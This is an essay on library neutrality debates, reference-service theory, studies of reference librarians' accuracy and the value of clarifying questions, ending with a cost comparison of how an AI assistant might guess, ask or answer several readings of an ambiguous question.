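In the American Library Association's *ALA Intellectual Freedom Committee Report to Council* (2021), the group's first answer was "radical empathy", the political scientist Terri Givens's idea of understanding other people's pain and the origins of one's own biases. The group argued that neutrality in a system with unequal power supports the inequality. It still wanted diverse perspectives in collections and "objectivity in providing access to facts". It departed most clearly from the principle of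 serving all users alike, because it asked library workers to put marginalised people's safety and needs before privileged people's comfort.

### Replies to the critics

The argument is older than these documents. In 1972 David Berninghausen, a former chair of the association's Intellectual Freedom Committee, argued that librarians should not advocate for social causes outside their expertise. He had defended the freedom to read against the right in the McCarthy years, and by the 1970s he saw a threat to it from the new left as well. Patricia Schuman of Brooklyn College was among the librarians who objected.

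Berninghausen gives a reason for a librarians' association to stay out of foreign policy. But he does little to answer Bourg and Drabinski, because librarians are experts in choosing books and can't avoid doing it.

Dudley and Wright concede more, accepting that librarians are political actors and that public libraries are agencies of the state, but they take this as a reason for neutrality. They argue that people in any town disagree about what justice requires, so an institution that all of them pay for should give them fair procedures for disagreeing. *ALA adopts new Code of Ethics principle on racial and social justice* (2021) announced a ninth principle, added to the American Library Association's code in June 2021, that commits librarians to dismantling "systemic and individual biases". Dudley and Wright ask who would decide which people are the oppressors, and whether public employees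 should try to correct what is in a reader's mind.

Anderson replies to Bourg that a library can take sides on some things and not on others. Libraries openly favour literacy, privacy and equal access, and nobody thinks they should be neutral about those, but they should still be neutral between candidates in an election. This seems to me to answer Bourg's dictionary argument, which shows only that libraries aren't neutral about whether libraries should exist.

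This argument is weaker against Drabinski's point about money, since money spent on one item can't be spent on another. Even so, a librarian who can't be perfectly impartial can be more impartial or less, and readers will notice the difference.

The resolution cites five works for the claim that neutrality had encouraged white supremacy, but only those by Eino Sierpe and Jennifer Ferretti make the claim directly. Sierpe relies partly on Ferretti, who mostly asserts it. Knowles, who spoke for neutrality in the 2018 debate, also defends it in the cited piece. A study by Dani Scott and Laura Saunders found that librarians define neutrality inconsistently, but the study did not connect it with white supremacy. Todd Honma's article is about race in library studies and barely mentions library neutrality.

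So the citations don't establish the council's claim. It could still be partly true, and the board's inaction in 1933 would have been better evidence for it than most of what the drafters cited.

Another objection comes from the director of a seminary library, who argues for "hospitality" in place of neutrality in *Neutrality and Theological Libraries*, a panel discussion. Students can't ask about a field they have never heard of, but they may discover it if the librarian openly disagrees with their argument and explains why. This is a good objection to withholding one's opinion, because a reader given four sources may not know that specialists abandoned one of them years ago.

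But the director works at a school with fewer than 300 students, most of whom share its values. The same panel quotes an essay in which John Wenzler, a California librarian, argues that advocacy and neutrality rarely conflict when librarian and reader have similar moral outlooks, but that the librarian has to give up one or the other when the reader's aims are fundamentally opposed to the librarian's.

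### A dangerous request

In 1976 Robert Hauptman reported a test in the *Wilson Library Bulletin*. He had asked reference librarians at thirteen public and academic libraries for information on making an explosive device, letting them know that he wanted it to be able to destroy a house. None refused on ethical grounds. Hauptman concluded that librarians had put their role as suppliers of information ahead of their responsibility to society. Robert Dowd got much the same result in 1989 with a question about an illegal drug.

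Hauptman tested whether librarians serve all users alike and keep their moral opinions to themselves. He didn't ask for a range of views, so the test has no bearing on whether a library should hold books on both sides of a question or give them equal weight.

Foskett's "no morals" seems to commit a librarian to helping. McMenemy (2007), in *Librarians and ethical neutrality*, returned to the creed to ask whether librarians can be ethically neutral in every encounter. LaRue's version leaves more room for refusing. He separated speech from action, which lets a library be neutral between opinions without being neutral about what people plan to do. He drew the line at imminent physical danger, so a librarian could turn away someone who named a target and still help a member of a hated party find its manifesto.

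It is still unclear how to treat a stranger who names no target. A reference interview might help, but someone planning a crime can claim to be writing a novel, and the librarian may be unable to tell them from a real novelist. Librarians who refuse all such requests will mostly turn away novelists and curious people, though helping everyone may occasionally help a criminal. Thirteen visits by one man can't show how often either happens, but they do suggest that the librarians he met had no practice in treating the request as an ethical question.

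### Holocaust denial on the shelves

Nancy Pearl, *Library Journal*'s 2011 Librarian of the Year, spoke on a panel against book bans at the association's conference in June 2022. Pearl, who is Jewish, said that libraries should not exclude books by Holocaust deniers, though she described her disgust at such books. The children's author Jason Reynolds, on the same panel, said that this felt dangerous to him at first, but that fighting book bans had to include "all the books".

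Wenzler reports in *Library Twitter's Push-Button Shushing Action* that Kelsey Bogan, a school librarian in the audience, responded with a Twitter post saying that Holocaust denial was harmful misinformation and asking the panelists to reconsider. The post got 786 likes, while official posts about the conference usually got 30 to 60, and almost everyone who replied condemned Pearl. Reynolds then explained that he had not meant to include Holocaust denial.

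Pearl withdrew her remarks. She had learned in library school in the 1960s that libraries should include all viewpoints, and had stocked denial books when she ran collection development in Tulsa. She wrote that a reader who found one in those days would probably have then consulted an encyclopedia or a librarian and found the correction. Now, she wrote, the reader would go to Facebook, whose algorithm would lead to more denial material.

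Wenzler agreed with Pearl's original view and was not persuaded by the retraction. He thinks the reader of the 1980s was more likely to have asked a friend in a bar than a librarian, and that a reader today can check Wikipedia in a minute. He also asks why librarians who can't trust readers with this falsehood would trust them with the half-truths in thousands of other books. Their disagreement depends largely on what readers of denial books do next, and neither he nor Pearl offers evidence about that.

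Pearl's case tests whether a library should hold all views even when the question is settled. The fallibility argument hardly applies, because there is no serious chance that historians are wrong about whether the Holocaust happened. The argument from respect still applies, and so does a practical one. In 1939 Lawrence Heyl, who chaired the association's book-buying committee, told libraries to stock *Mein Kampf* because Americans needed to know what was going on in Germany. A student of antisemitism today needs to read Holocaust deniers for much the same reason, although that is a better argument for a university library than for a small branch with one shelf of history.

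Many of Pearl's critics thought she was asking for equal weight, and one complained of a "'both sides' argument". But a library doesn't have to present a denial book as history. The Library of Congress has a subject heading for Holocaust denial, so readers can see what kind of subject this is before they open a book. That heading is hard to call viewpoint-neutral, and it may serve readers better than removing the book or shelving it without comment among the histories.

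### The dispute since 2022

The working group issued its final report in July 2022 without agreeing on a replacement for neutrality. By then the association had a more urgent problem, a rise in attempts to remove or restrict library books. The American Library Association's *Resolution Reaffirming ALA's commitment to Intellectual Freedom* (2024) reports that people tried to have 4,240 different titles removed or restricted in 2023, compared with 223 in 2020. Most of the challenges were to books representing the views of marginalised groups, including gay and transgender people. The best defence of those books in the association's policies is the second article of the Library Bill of Rights, under which a library holds material presenting all points of view, whether or not people approve of them.

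Anderson called the association's message incoherent because it demanded impartial libraries while condemning "neutrality rhetoric". The two positions are easier to reconcile if the council meant to reject staying silent and giving views equal weight, but still keep broad collections. The resolution doesn't make that distinction.

Some of neutrality's new defenders give the word yet another meaning. In 2023 a group of librarians started a rival to the American Library Association, the Association of Library Professionals. One of its founders, Caleb May, set out its position in the U.S. Department of Education's *Reviving Library Neutrality in an Age of Activism*. May wants libraries to offer books impartially to everyone, and to choose and place them according to the "standards and sensibilities" of their communities. A town that disliked books about gay teenagers could then keep those books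 out of the children's section, or not buy them, and call its library neutral. The American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights would forbid that, though the association's national plan of 1938 had allowed for censorship by "the community's own standards of good taste".

People were still arguing about the 2021 resolution in June 2025, when the education blogger Joanne Jacobs passed on a complaint that the association had "explicitly rejected viewpoint neutrality". The complaint overstates what happened, because the council condemned neutrality rhetoric but did not change the second article of the Bill.

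## The case for giving one answer

The librarians who argued over neutrality mostly assumed that readers would do the reading themselves. Others have thought that many readers shouldn't have to. Someone who phones a library to ask when a bridge opened wants the date, and since at least 1930 some librarians have wanted to answer much harder questions just as directly.

### How much should the librarian do?

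In his 1930 textbook *Reference Work*, James Wyer sorted librarians' ideas of their job into conservative, moderate and liberal theories. Wynar's *Reference Theory* (1967) summarises the conservative theory as the view that a library should organise its material well and teach people to help themselves. Bishop held this view because he doubted that librarians could ever learn enough about scholars' subjects to give them expert help. The moderate theory went beyond teaching, and Wyer thought many libraries had already got that far. Wyer himself held the liberal theory, that libraries should find or create the means to satisfy everyone who asked, and he thought no other theory was tenable.

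Samuel Rothstein, a librarian at the University of British Columbia, renamed the theories minimum, middling and maximum in a 1960 talk, *Reference service*. He thought minimum service came partly from a belief in education and partly from fear. Librarians feared never having enough staff, being asked for too much, and making mistakes. He called the last fear "errorophobia". Librarians who gave middling service were inconsistent. They would probably point a visitor who wanted Babe Ruth's home run record to a sports encyclopedia, but look it up for anyone who telephoned.

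Rothstein wanted maximum service, in which the librarian supplies the information itself and checks it. His test was whether the time the person saved was worth more than the time the librarian spent. He thought only students needed lessons in searching, and everyone else had no more reason to learn to search than to learn to fix a carburetor.

Maximum service can produce a report instead of a one-line verdict. One of Rothstein's examples was the librarian of a chemical company, who searched the literature and wrote reports on the state of the art. If experts disagreed, a good report would describe the disagreement, so the company's chemists could learn of it without searching and comparing the literature themselves.

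### Why chemists get answers and students get lessons

The chemical company had a special library, like the ones Taylor studied. Wynar lists the differences Mary Anders saw in 1964 between special libraries and others. Special librarians teach less and do more of the searching. They supply information rather than the tools for finding it. They also work under more time pressure and get on better with their users, and some are subject specialists.

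Much of this follows from who pays. A law firm pays both its lawyers and its librarian, and a lawyer's time usually costs more, so the firm loses money when a lawyer does the librarian's searching. Hospitals have a similar reason to use librarians. *A core competency model for clinical informationists* (Hashemian, Zare-Farashbandi et al., 2021) explains that clinicians may lack both the time and the skill to search, so a specialist gives them filtered information. The first program to put librarians on medical teams began at the University of Missouri in the early 1970s, according to *Skills and key education needed for clinical librarians*.

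Learning to search is part of a university education. In *Reference Desk Reflection*, Ofstedal (2025) describes watching librarians teach at New York University's reference desk. Her example is showing a student where to look up the location of any call number, instead of just saying which floor the book is on. But in Rothstein's account, university librarians would trace a quotation or even compile a bibliography for a professor, while watching out for students who wanted someone to do their assignments.

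Harris (1992), in *Bibliographic Instruction*, compared the views of 288 Canadian librarians, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Statement | University | Public | Special |
|---|---|---|---|
| The primary goal of reference is to provide information | 4.69 | 6.00 | 5.29 |
| The primary goal is to help users become independent | 5.59 | 4.37 | 3.61 |
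| Teaching is as important as providing information | 6.02 | 4.15 | 3.76 |
| Librarians should avoid spoon-feeding users | 4.56 | 4.02 | 3.22 |

Of the groups surveyed, public librarians agreed most strongly that the goal was to provide information, though their agreement with the other three statements fell between that of the other groups. One public librarian compared library users to a shopper who wants to know where the cat food is, not why the store put it there. Fewer than half of the librarians who received the questionnaire returned it, so those with strong views on teaching may be overrepresented.

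Budgets also influence whether librarians teach people or answer their questions. Some university and public librarians told Harris that they taught people because they couldn't afford to answer everyone, and some special librarians said they didn't have enough staff to teach.

Another argument for teaching is fairness. Nielsen (1982), in *Teacher or Intermediary*, pointed out that most library users never ask a librarian anything, so maximum service goes to the few who do. Teaching spreads the benefit more widely. This argument depends on librarians' time being scarce. Nielsen also suspected that some librarians wanted to supply answers because it made them look more like doctors, who have higher status than teachers.

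### The argument from expertise and time

The general case for giving one answer starts from the claim that most factual questions are settled. Someone who knows the sources can usually judge them more reliably than a newcomer can, and in less time. A librarian who hands over a list leaves the comparison to the person less able to do it, so the librarian should compare the sources and give the answer.

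Rothstein gave no figures for how many questions are settled, and this claim is much safer for questions about dates than for questions about diets. His argument about expertise and time is better. By 1960 scientists were publishing more than any researcher could follow even in a single field, so it made sense for somebody to specialise in finding things out.

*Just-in-Time Information Improved Decision-Making in Primary Care* (McGowan, Hogg and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in Ontario that tested part of this. Its 88 participants, nearly all doctors, sent librarians questions that came up while they were seeing patients. The librarians answered all 1,889 questions, but software blocked a random quarter of the answers, so the participants had to handle those questions without the librarians' help.

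The librarians took 13.7 minutes per question on average, and the doctors took 20.3 minutes when they looked for an answer themselves. The doctors looked for answers to only 40.5% of the blocked questions, and did nothing further about roughly a quarter of them. If trained professionals with a patient to treat often don't look things up, a tired parent probably won't compare four studies of melatonin.

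Doctors said that 63% of the librarians' answers had a highly positive effect on their thinking or decisions, compared with 15% for the questions the librarians didn't answer. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit. The doctors knew which questions the librarians had answered, and their most common complaint about the others was that they received too little information or none. The trial also compared an answer with no help, so it can't show that one answer is better than a short list of sources. The researchers didn't score the answers for accuracy.

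The librarians had a sensible rule for what to send the doctors. They looked for one high-quality source, but if they found conflicting information, they sent both sources.

### Ready reference

The case for giving one answer is clearest for ready-reference questions, which ask for a single fact. Even Spofford, who in 1900 said readers should do their own research, had written in 1876 that the most useful librarian helps every reader "put his finger on the fact he wants". Singer (2010) quotes this in *Ready Reference Collections* and traces how librarians came to keep a few dependable books within reach of the desk. One librarian thought the ideal collection would have only the most authoritative source on each subject. To build such a collection, librarians would have to compare sources before anyone asked a question.

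In *A Thirty-Year Reflection on the Value of Reference*, Murray (2016) recalls working on the Carnegie Library of Pittsburgh's telephone service, where staff had five minutes per call before they had to pass the question to a specialist. Some callers wanted to settle bets in bars. One needed the number of the nearest domestic abuse shelter, and giving her or him a list of books on domestic violence would have been cruel. The service took 65,891 calls in 1977, its first year, and 119,262 in 1996. By 2015 calls had fallen to 27,123, of which fewer than a third were reference questions.

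Murray thinks that the web took over only the easiest questions, and that a simple question often opens a larger one. He would give the caller who asked why islands don't float an article on how islands form, rather than one sentence. Other callers had a fact wrong. One wanted a list of the pilgrims who sailed on the *Niña*, the *Pinta* and the *Santa María*, which were Columbus's ships. The right single answer is a correction. A librarian who found a list of pilgrims instead would have made things worse.

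Unlike a date or an address, the right dose of a drug often depends on the person. A librarian can read out the dose printed on a bottle of melatonin, but can't say whether a particular six-year-old should take it. Even the Ontario librarians, whose users were doctors, did not take questions about drug doses. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Policy Regarding Medical Research Assistance* warns library users that "There are no simple health questions." That is a little too strong, since someone may only want to know what an abbreviation on a prescription means, but it is a good warning about doses.

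### The designers' case

Designers of search systems came to similar conclusions. *Semantic Web Techniques for Yellow Page Service Providers* (2012) compares getting a page of search results to being shown the right rack in a library. The user still has to open the pages, find the relevant passages and put an answer together. On this view, people want answers rather than documents, and having to read the documents is a burden.

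Engineers had already tried to remove that effort. *Question Negotiation and the Technological Environment* (Janes and Silverstein, 2003) describes MULDER, a 2001 program that took questions such as "Who was the first American in space?", searched the web and extracted an answer. In its designers' tests, it found more of the answers than Google or AskJeeves did, with less effort from the user. Janes and Silverstein noted that the designers' "factual questions" were what librarians call ready reference. Today's AI summaries go far beyond ready reference, and people can also ask about contested subjects such as assisted dying.

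Designers also argue that direct answers please users. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by staff of the Chinese search company Baidu, calls user satisfaction the gold standard for judging search. It notes that clicks are now harder to interpret. Designers have usually taken it as a good sign when someone spends more than 30 seconds on a page, but if the page was listed below an AI summary, it may mean that the summary left something out. Asking people directly whether they are satisfied avoids this problem, but people can be satisfied with a wrong or incomplete answer.

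In Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, AI summaries reduced clicks but didn't make people any more satisfied, so the evidence that summaries please people is weaker than designers might expect. Defenders can reply that the same satisfaction with fewer clicks is still a gain, at least for people who got a correct answer.

### What a single answer leaves out

A direct answer is fast and convenient, but people risk errors and consider fewer possibilities before deciding. Martin Potthast, a computer scientist, called this trade-off the "dilemma of the direct answer" in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020).

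A single answer can sound more certain than it should. "Melatonin is safe for children" sounds as certain as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", though the evidence for it is much weaker. The usual reply is that the assistant can say how confident it is. It could tell a parent that short-term use looks safe for most children, but that nobody has good evidence about years of nightly use. That is still one answer, and it takes about five seconds to read. The warning probably has to go in the answer itself, because *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024) found that people want to spend very little time on explanations of search results. The stated confidence also has to be accurate to be helpful. If an assistant attaches the same caution to every answer, people can't tell which answers have weaker evidence.

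Another complaint is that people who receive answers never learn to find them. Eckel (2007), in *Fostering Self-Regulated Learning at the Reference Desk*, quotes James Elmborg, who thought that librarians who answer a student's question without explaining how they found the answer take the question away from the student and make the student dependent. Eckel also cites a survey in which library users were more satisfied when the librarian included some teaching.

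Elmborg's objection is persuasive for students, who will need to do research again, but much less so for someone who wants the address of a shelter. Librarians can answer first and then offer to show how they found the answer. Eckel reports that William Katz once wrote that librarians couldn't consistently both teach and solve people's problems, but later accepted teaching at the desk if the person had a choice. Giving people that choice seems right for adults, but students in a hurry will often decline the lesson, and they may need it most.

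The hardest objection to meet is that a single wrong answer looks just like a right one, whereas two sources that disagree at least show the reader that something needs checking. The usual remedy is to cite sources. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's AI summaries were more credible than the other sites on the first page of results, which supports the claim that an expert, or here a machine, can choose sources well. But a summary can still misreport a good source, and few readers will find out. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of browsing in 2025, found that people very rarely clicked on the cited sources. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries didn't necessarily cause the whole difference, because people may have been asking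 different kinds of questions in the two cases.

A citation can still help someone who doesn't click, because it names the source, and a pediatricians' association deserves more trust than a supplement shop. But people who accept a single answer mostly rely on whoever supplied it to be right. Rothstein called this faith, and he had no data on how often librarians deserved it. Nielsen wrote in 1982 that the few careful evaluations of question-answering in libraries had results so distressing that librarians often pretended nobody had published them.

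## How often reference librarians answer correctly, and whether the interview is the reason

The best-known evaluations of reference librarians are unobtrusive tests, in which researchers pose as library users. Terence Crowley ran the first one in 1967. Most later tests found that librarians answered between 50% and 60% of the questions correctly. Some researchers also recorded what the librarians did, and these records are the main evidence on whether interviewing people leads to better answers.

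### How an unobtrusive test works

The researchers write a set of questions and look up the answers. They then train people called proxies, often library students, to phone or visit libraries and ask the questions as if they needed the answers. Each proxy writes down the reply, and the researchers score it. The librarians don't know about the test, so they have no reason to try harder than usual.

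Thomas Childers, who worked with Crowley on the early tests, reviewed the method in a collection edited by Allen (1991), *Evaluation of Public Services and Public Services Personnel*. He describes how Terry Weech and Herbert Goldhor checked whether the disguise matters. They put the same questions to good public libraries in Illinois both openly and in disguise, and librarians who didn't know about the test got somewhat fewer right, though the difference was not large. In two other studies, reported in *Success in answering reference questions* (1987), librarians knew they were being tested and still scored in the usual range.

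Nearly all the test questions are short, factual and unambiguous, because every proxy has to ask them in the same way and the scorers have to recognise a right answer. A question like "Is melatonin safe?" would be useless in such a test. Even with factual questions, the scorers must make some arbitrary decisions. Childers wonders whether a librarian asked for the postal abbreviation for Alaska must say that both letters are capitals with no punctuation, or whether "a, k" is enough.

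Childers also points out that researchers worded their questions so that librarians would seldom need to clarify them. This made the scores more consistent, but it left out the vague questions that an interview should help with most.

### The 55 percent rule

In 1986 Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published a test of 26 public and academic libraries. Graduate students asked each library 15 questions that could be answered from federal government publications it held. Tewell (2010), in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, reports that librarians answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Specialists in government documents got 65% right and general reference librarians 59%. Hernon and McClure combined this result with earlier ones, which went as low as 50%, and announced a "55 percent rule", a lower rate than the 62% in their own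 test.

The librarians gave two-thirds of their correct answers within three minutes and 89% within five. They referred the proxy elsewhere in only 17% of cases.

The other famous test took place in Maryland in 1983, and Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward published the results in 1985. Proxies asked the same 40 "moderately difficult" questions at each of 60 public library branches, half in person and half by phone, for a total of 2,400. They got a full, correct answer 54.9% of the time.

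Librarians in the two studies succeeded at similar rates but failed in different ways. In Hernon and McClure's test, 64% of the failures were wrong answers. In Maryland, only 136 of the 2,400 questions got a wrong answer, and most of the other failures were partial answers, directions or no answer. So when a Maryland librarian gave a full answer, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with about seven in ten for Hernon and McClure's librarians. Those figures matter more than the 55% to someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer, because people who get no answer know to keep looking.

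### Why the figures differ

Dudak, in *The Myth of Half Right Reference*, traced the claim that librarians are right half the time back to the Maryland study and then rescored the results:

| What the proxy received | Share of questions | Gers and Seward's score | Dudak's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, with or without its source | 54.9% | Correct | Correct |
| A source containing the answer | 10.1% | Not correct | Correct |
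| Directions within the library that led to the answer | 8.4% | Not correct | Correct |
| No answer, but directions to somewhere else | 7.3% | Not correct | Correct |
| Partial answer | 3.4% | Not correct | Partial |
| Wrong answer | 5.7% | Not correct | Incorrect |
| Directions within the library that did not lead to the answer | 5.2% | Not correct | Incorrect |
| No answer and no directions | 5.0% | Not correct | Incorrect |

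By Dudak's scoring, librarians answered correctly 80.7% of the time. Much of the gap comes from the old disagreement about how much a librarian should do. Rothstein would have wanted the librarian to give the answer, while a librarian who believes in teaching would be content to hand over the right almanac. Dudak's figure is too generous in one respect, because it counts every referral outside the library as correct, whether or not the other place had the answer. Without those referrals, the figure is 73.4%.

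The difficulty of the questions matters even more. Agosto and Anderton, in *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, phoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five questions, such as who the governor was and what the French word for "chiropractor" is. Librarians answered 117 of 125 correctly, or 93.6%, though they named no source in 86 of the calls. Juris Dilevko and Elizabeth Dolan phoned 21 Canadian public libraries with questions drawn from current news, including whether a certain gasoline additive was legal to sell in Canada. Those libraries scored 34.2%, even with credit for referrals that worked.

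Agosto and Anderton also describe the librarian Andrew Hubbertz's argument that the steady 55% is partly a product of test design. Researchers often drop questions that nearly all libraries get right or nearly all get wrong, because those questions don't help distinguish good libraries from bad ones. The remaining questions will produce a score somewhere in the middle, and that score depends on how hard the researchers made the test.

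Critics have also asked whether the test questions resemble those people bring to a library. Tewell thinks obscure facts from government publications are harder than most, and notes that including routine questions would raise the score dramatically. According to *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (Whitlatch, 1989), Hernon and McClure told a reviewer that factual and bibliographic questions are "two of the easier types". Both views could be right, since facts are usually easier to find than material for a thesis, but some are very hard to find. Childers estimated that short factual questions were about an eighth of the demand at a public library's reference desk. But of two researchers who counted such questions, one found they made up about half of those asked by phone, and the other about half of those asked in person.

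In 2002 John Richardson's article "Reference Is Better Than We Thought" gave a much higher estimate of librarians' accuracy. Easier questions or more lenient scoring could have produced the higher figure even if librarians had not improved.

I don't think anyone can say from these studies how often a person who walks into a library gets a right answer. But Hubbertz's criticism is less of a problem for comparisons within a study. If librarians who interviewed people did better than librarians who didn't, on the same questions and with the same scoring, we still need to explain the difference.

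### Would the user come back?

Joan Durrance thought accuracy was too narrow a measure. In a 1989 study, she had library students visit reference desks and then say whether they would return to the same librarian with another question. They were willing to 63% of the time. Their willingness was closely related to whether they thought the answer was accurate and to how well the librarian had interviewed them and worked out what they needed.

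This measure can include vague questions, which tests of accuracy can't easily score, and it also takes account of librarians' manner. For *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, Jardine surveyed users at the University at Albany only about librarians' behaviour, reasoning that people judge a librarian's attitude and interest as well as the answer.

But Childers cites a study by Patsy Hansel in which a library answered 75% of questions correctly, while 90% of the proxies were satisfied and 97% would have recommended the library. So at least 15% of the proxies were satisfied without getting a correct answer. Real users would probably be even easier to please, since they don't know the answer in advance.

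Patricia Dewdney and Catherine Ross built on Durrance's work in "Flying a Light Aircraft" (1994), the first report of what became the Library Visit Study at the University of Western Ontario. Library students again went to reference desks as users and recorded what happened. Librarians asked a clarifying question in only 51% of visits between 1991 and 1993, and in 48% in a second round from 1998 to 2000. So about half the visits involved no interview, more than a decade after Dervin and Dewdney published their interview method. Librarians asked some version of the closing check in a little over a third of visits.

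Durrance later found that people were most willing to return when the librarian began with an open question. Librarians did this in 27% of her cases, and were more likely to begin with a statement or a closed question.

Some of the missing interviews may have been unnecessary, but at least some of the reference librarians in the Library Visit Study who didn't ask questions must have been guessing what the students wanted.

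### What the accurate librarians did

Dyson (1999), in *Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service*, reports that the Maryland researchers found accuracy was associated with how the librarian communicated, but not with the size of the reference collection, the number of staff, how busy the desk was or how long the librarian spent on the question. The researchers had expected the best-equipped libraries to do best. Arthur, in *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department*, lists the behaviours that mattered: probing, paraphrasing, asking open questions, showing interest, seeming comfortable with the question, and following up at the end.

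Paraphrasing and following up take the least effort of these. Maryland librarians asked the closing question, "Does this completely answer your question?", in only 12% of cases. When they did, the answer was correct 76% of the time, compared with 52% when they didn't.

That 24-point gap could arise even if the follow-up question helped no one, though the gap is often quoted as a reason to ask. Librarians who have found nothing have no reason to ask whether they have completely answered the question. If librarians asked only when they had given an answer or a source, then by the study's counts their answers would have been correct about 76% of the time when they asked and about 74% when they didn't, which would remove nearly all of the gap. Librarians probably didn't follow this pattern exactly, so the true effect could be larger than two points, but we can't tell from the raw figures how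 much larger.

The figures for questioning before the search are harder to interpret. Later researchers cite Gers and Seward as finding that librarians who negotiated the question were right 62% of the time, that those who didn't were "almost never" right, and that negotiation took place in 49% of cases. These figures can't all describe the same 2,400 questions, because librarians would then have been right only about 30% of the time overall, not 55%. "Almost never" presumably applies to some smaller group of questions and should not be quoted as the general result of skipping the interview.

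Good librarians may also both interview more and know more. This explanation is somewhat weaker for the Maryland questions, because Arthur says the answers were in just a few basic reference books, so specialist knowledge should have mattered less than usual. But a librarian may seem comfortable with a question because they already know which book to open, and one who seems interested and friendly may be a conscientious person who would have checked the answer anyway.

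### The Maryland training

The best evidence that the behaviours themselves help comes from the training Maryland ran next. The state's library division designed a three-day workshop called "Better Communication Equals Better Reference" and trained more than 200 staff from 14 library systems. They practised on real questions from library users, taking turns as librarian, user and observer. Back at work, pairs of colleagues watched each other at the desk and gave feedback, because the trainers expected people to drop new habits that felt awkward.

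The division then ran a second survey in the same 60 branches. Trained librarians answered 77% of the questions correctly, and untrained ones 60%. The workshop was about communication, so better knowledge of reference books probably doesn't explain the difference. Two more surveys, the last in 1994, also found that librarians who used the behaviours did better. Dyson says that by then the lowest-scoring library system in the state was doing better than the highest-scoring one had in 1983.

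Dyson attributes the 17-point difference to the training, but does not say that staff were chosen for it at random. Those who attended may already have been better than their colleagues, and Dyson does not give a separate 1983 score for them. Managers who release staff for three days probably run better reference desks in other ways too, and Dyson mentions strong support from supervisors in the library that performed best. Trained staff had also just heard a great deal about how badly Maryland had done, which alone might have made them more careful.

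According to Childers, Hernon and McClure ran their own training experiment and found no effect. That makes it harder to treat 17 points as the typical benefit, but one such result doesn't show that interviewing is useless, since training often fails to change what people do.

The profession has been less cautious. Ohio Library Council's *Module 3*, a lesson for library staff, gives a similar checklist and says that these behaviours can matter much more than the size of the collection or the experience and education of the staff. The Maryland results support the claim about collection size but show much less about education, and they don't suggest that paraphrasing a question well can make up for not knowing where to look.

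I think the interview probably does make answers more accurate, but by less than the raw comparisons suggest. The workshop taught everything together, so its results can't show whether the improvement came from paraphrasing, the closing check or simply paying more attention.

### What chat transcripts add

Chat services leave a written record of every conversation, so researchers can study real questions without sending proxies. *Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) compared random samples of sessions from QuestionPoint, an international service shared by many libraries. Librarians gave a correct and complete answer with a citation to 78% of factual questions in 2004–2006 and to 90% by 2010. Both figures are far above the 55% that Hernon and McClure found, but real users may have asked easier questions, and librarians by then had the web.

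An earlier analysis of the 2004–2006 sample found that librarians clarified the question in 74% of the 592 sessions where the researchers thought it was possible, a much higher rate than in the Library Visit Study. In one session without clarification, a user asked whether a 15-year-old could start "diving classes", and the librarian spent several minutes finding the minimum age for scuba lessons. The user had meant to type "driving", a mistake that paraphrasing the question would have caught in seconds.

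The researchers concluded that clarifying the question improved accuracy considerably, citing figures of 73% and 21%. But both figures are shares of the correct answers. Of the 98 factual questions that librarians answered correctly, they had clarified 72 and not clarified 21, and the other five needed no clarification. Librarians clarified most questions, so most correct answers would follow a clarification even if clarifying made no difference.

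By the same counts, librarians correctly answered 72 of the 96 questions they clarified (75%) and 26 of the 38 they didn't (68%). With so few questions, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. Librarians may also have clarified the harder questions, which would hide some of the benefit. So the transcripts are consistent with clarifying having a modest effect or none, but they don't support the large effect that the 73% and 21% seem to show.

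They also show a limit of the closing check. In about a quarter of the sessions, someone else had given the user the question, nearly always as a school assignment. A pupil can say an article looks fine, but only the teacher knows whether it fits the assignment.

Chat librarians still skip some of the behaviours that Maryland recommended. In a study of 1,435 transcripts at Texas A&M University, librarians restated the question in only 10% of sessions and asked a closing question in 31%. The researchers suspected time pressure, since more than half of the users had said they were in a hurry. But people in a hurry don't necessarily resent questions. In another study, only 5 of 270 transcripts contained a negative reaction to a librarian's clarifying question.

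Comparing librarians with chatbots raises most of the same problems. A chatbot's score on one set of questions can't be compared with Maryland's 55% on another, just as Agosto and Anderton's 93.6% can't. *From Learning Tool to Teaching Partner* (2025) also describes some librarians using generative AI for questions outside their own subjects, which is making the two groups harder to separate. A fair test would put the same questions to librarians, chatbots and librarians using chatbots, and score all the answers by one rule. It should include some questions like the one about diving classes, where a correct answer to the question as typed doesn't help the person who asked it.

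## What clarifying questions do for people who use AI assistants

An AI assistant asked "Is melatonin safe?" faces the same choice as a reference librarian. It can guess who will take the melatonin, ask, or answer for each likely case. The best option depends on how often the guess would be right, how serious a wrong answer would be, and how much work the other two options would give the person.

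### Guess, ask or answer both

Suppose 70% of the people who ask this question mean an adult and 30% mean a child. An assistant that assumes an adult will answer the right question 70% of the time. If it asks first, it will answer the right one perhaps 95% of the time, since a few people will misread its question or give up. But everyone will have to reply before getting an answer. If it answers for both adults and children, everyone will get the answer they need, plus an extra one.

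To compare these options, give a right answer 10 points and a wrong one 0, then subtract points for effort. The costs below are only illustrative:

| Situation | Guess | Ask | Answer both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying costs 1 point, extra reading costs 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 8 | Ask |
| Replying costs 4, extra reading costs 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 | Answer both |
| Each costs 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 | Guess |
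| Each costs 4, and a wrong answer also does 20 points of harm | 1 | 4.5 | 6 | Answer both |

Guessing works best when one reading of a question is much more likely than the rest and a mistake does little harm. When there are two readings with short answers, answering both works best. Asking becomes more useful as the number of readings grows, because one clarifying question can separate ten readings about as easily as two. For example, the answer to "What is the minimum wage?" depends on the country and year, so asking which ones the user means is better than listing every answer.

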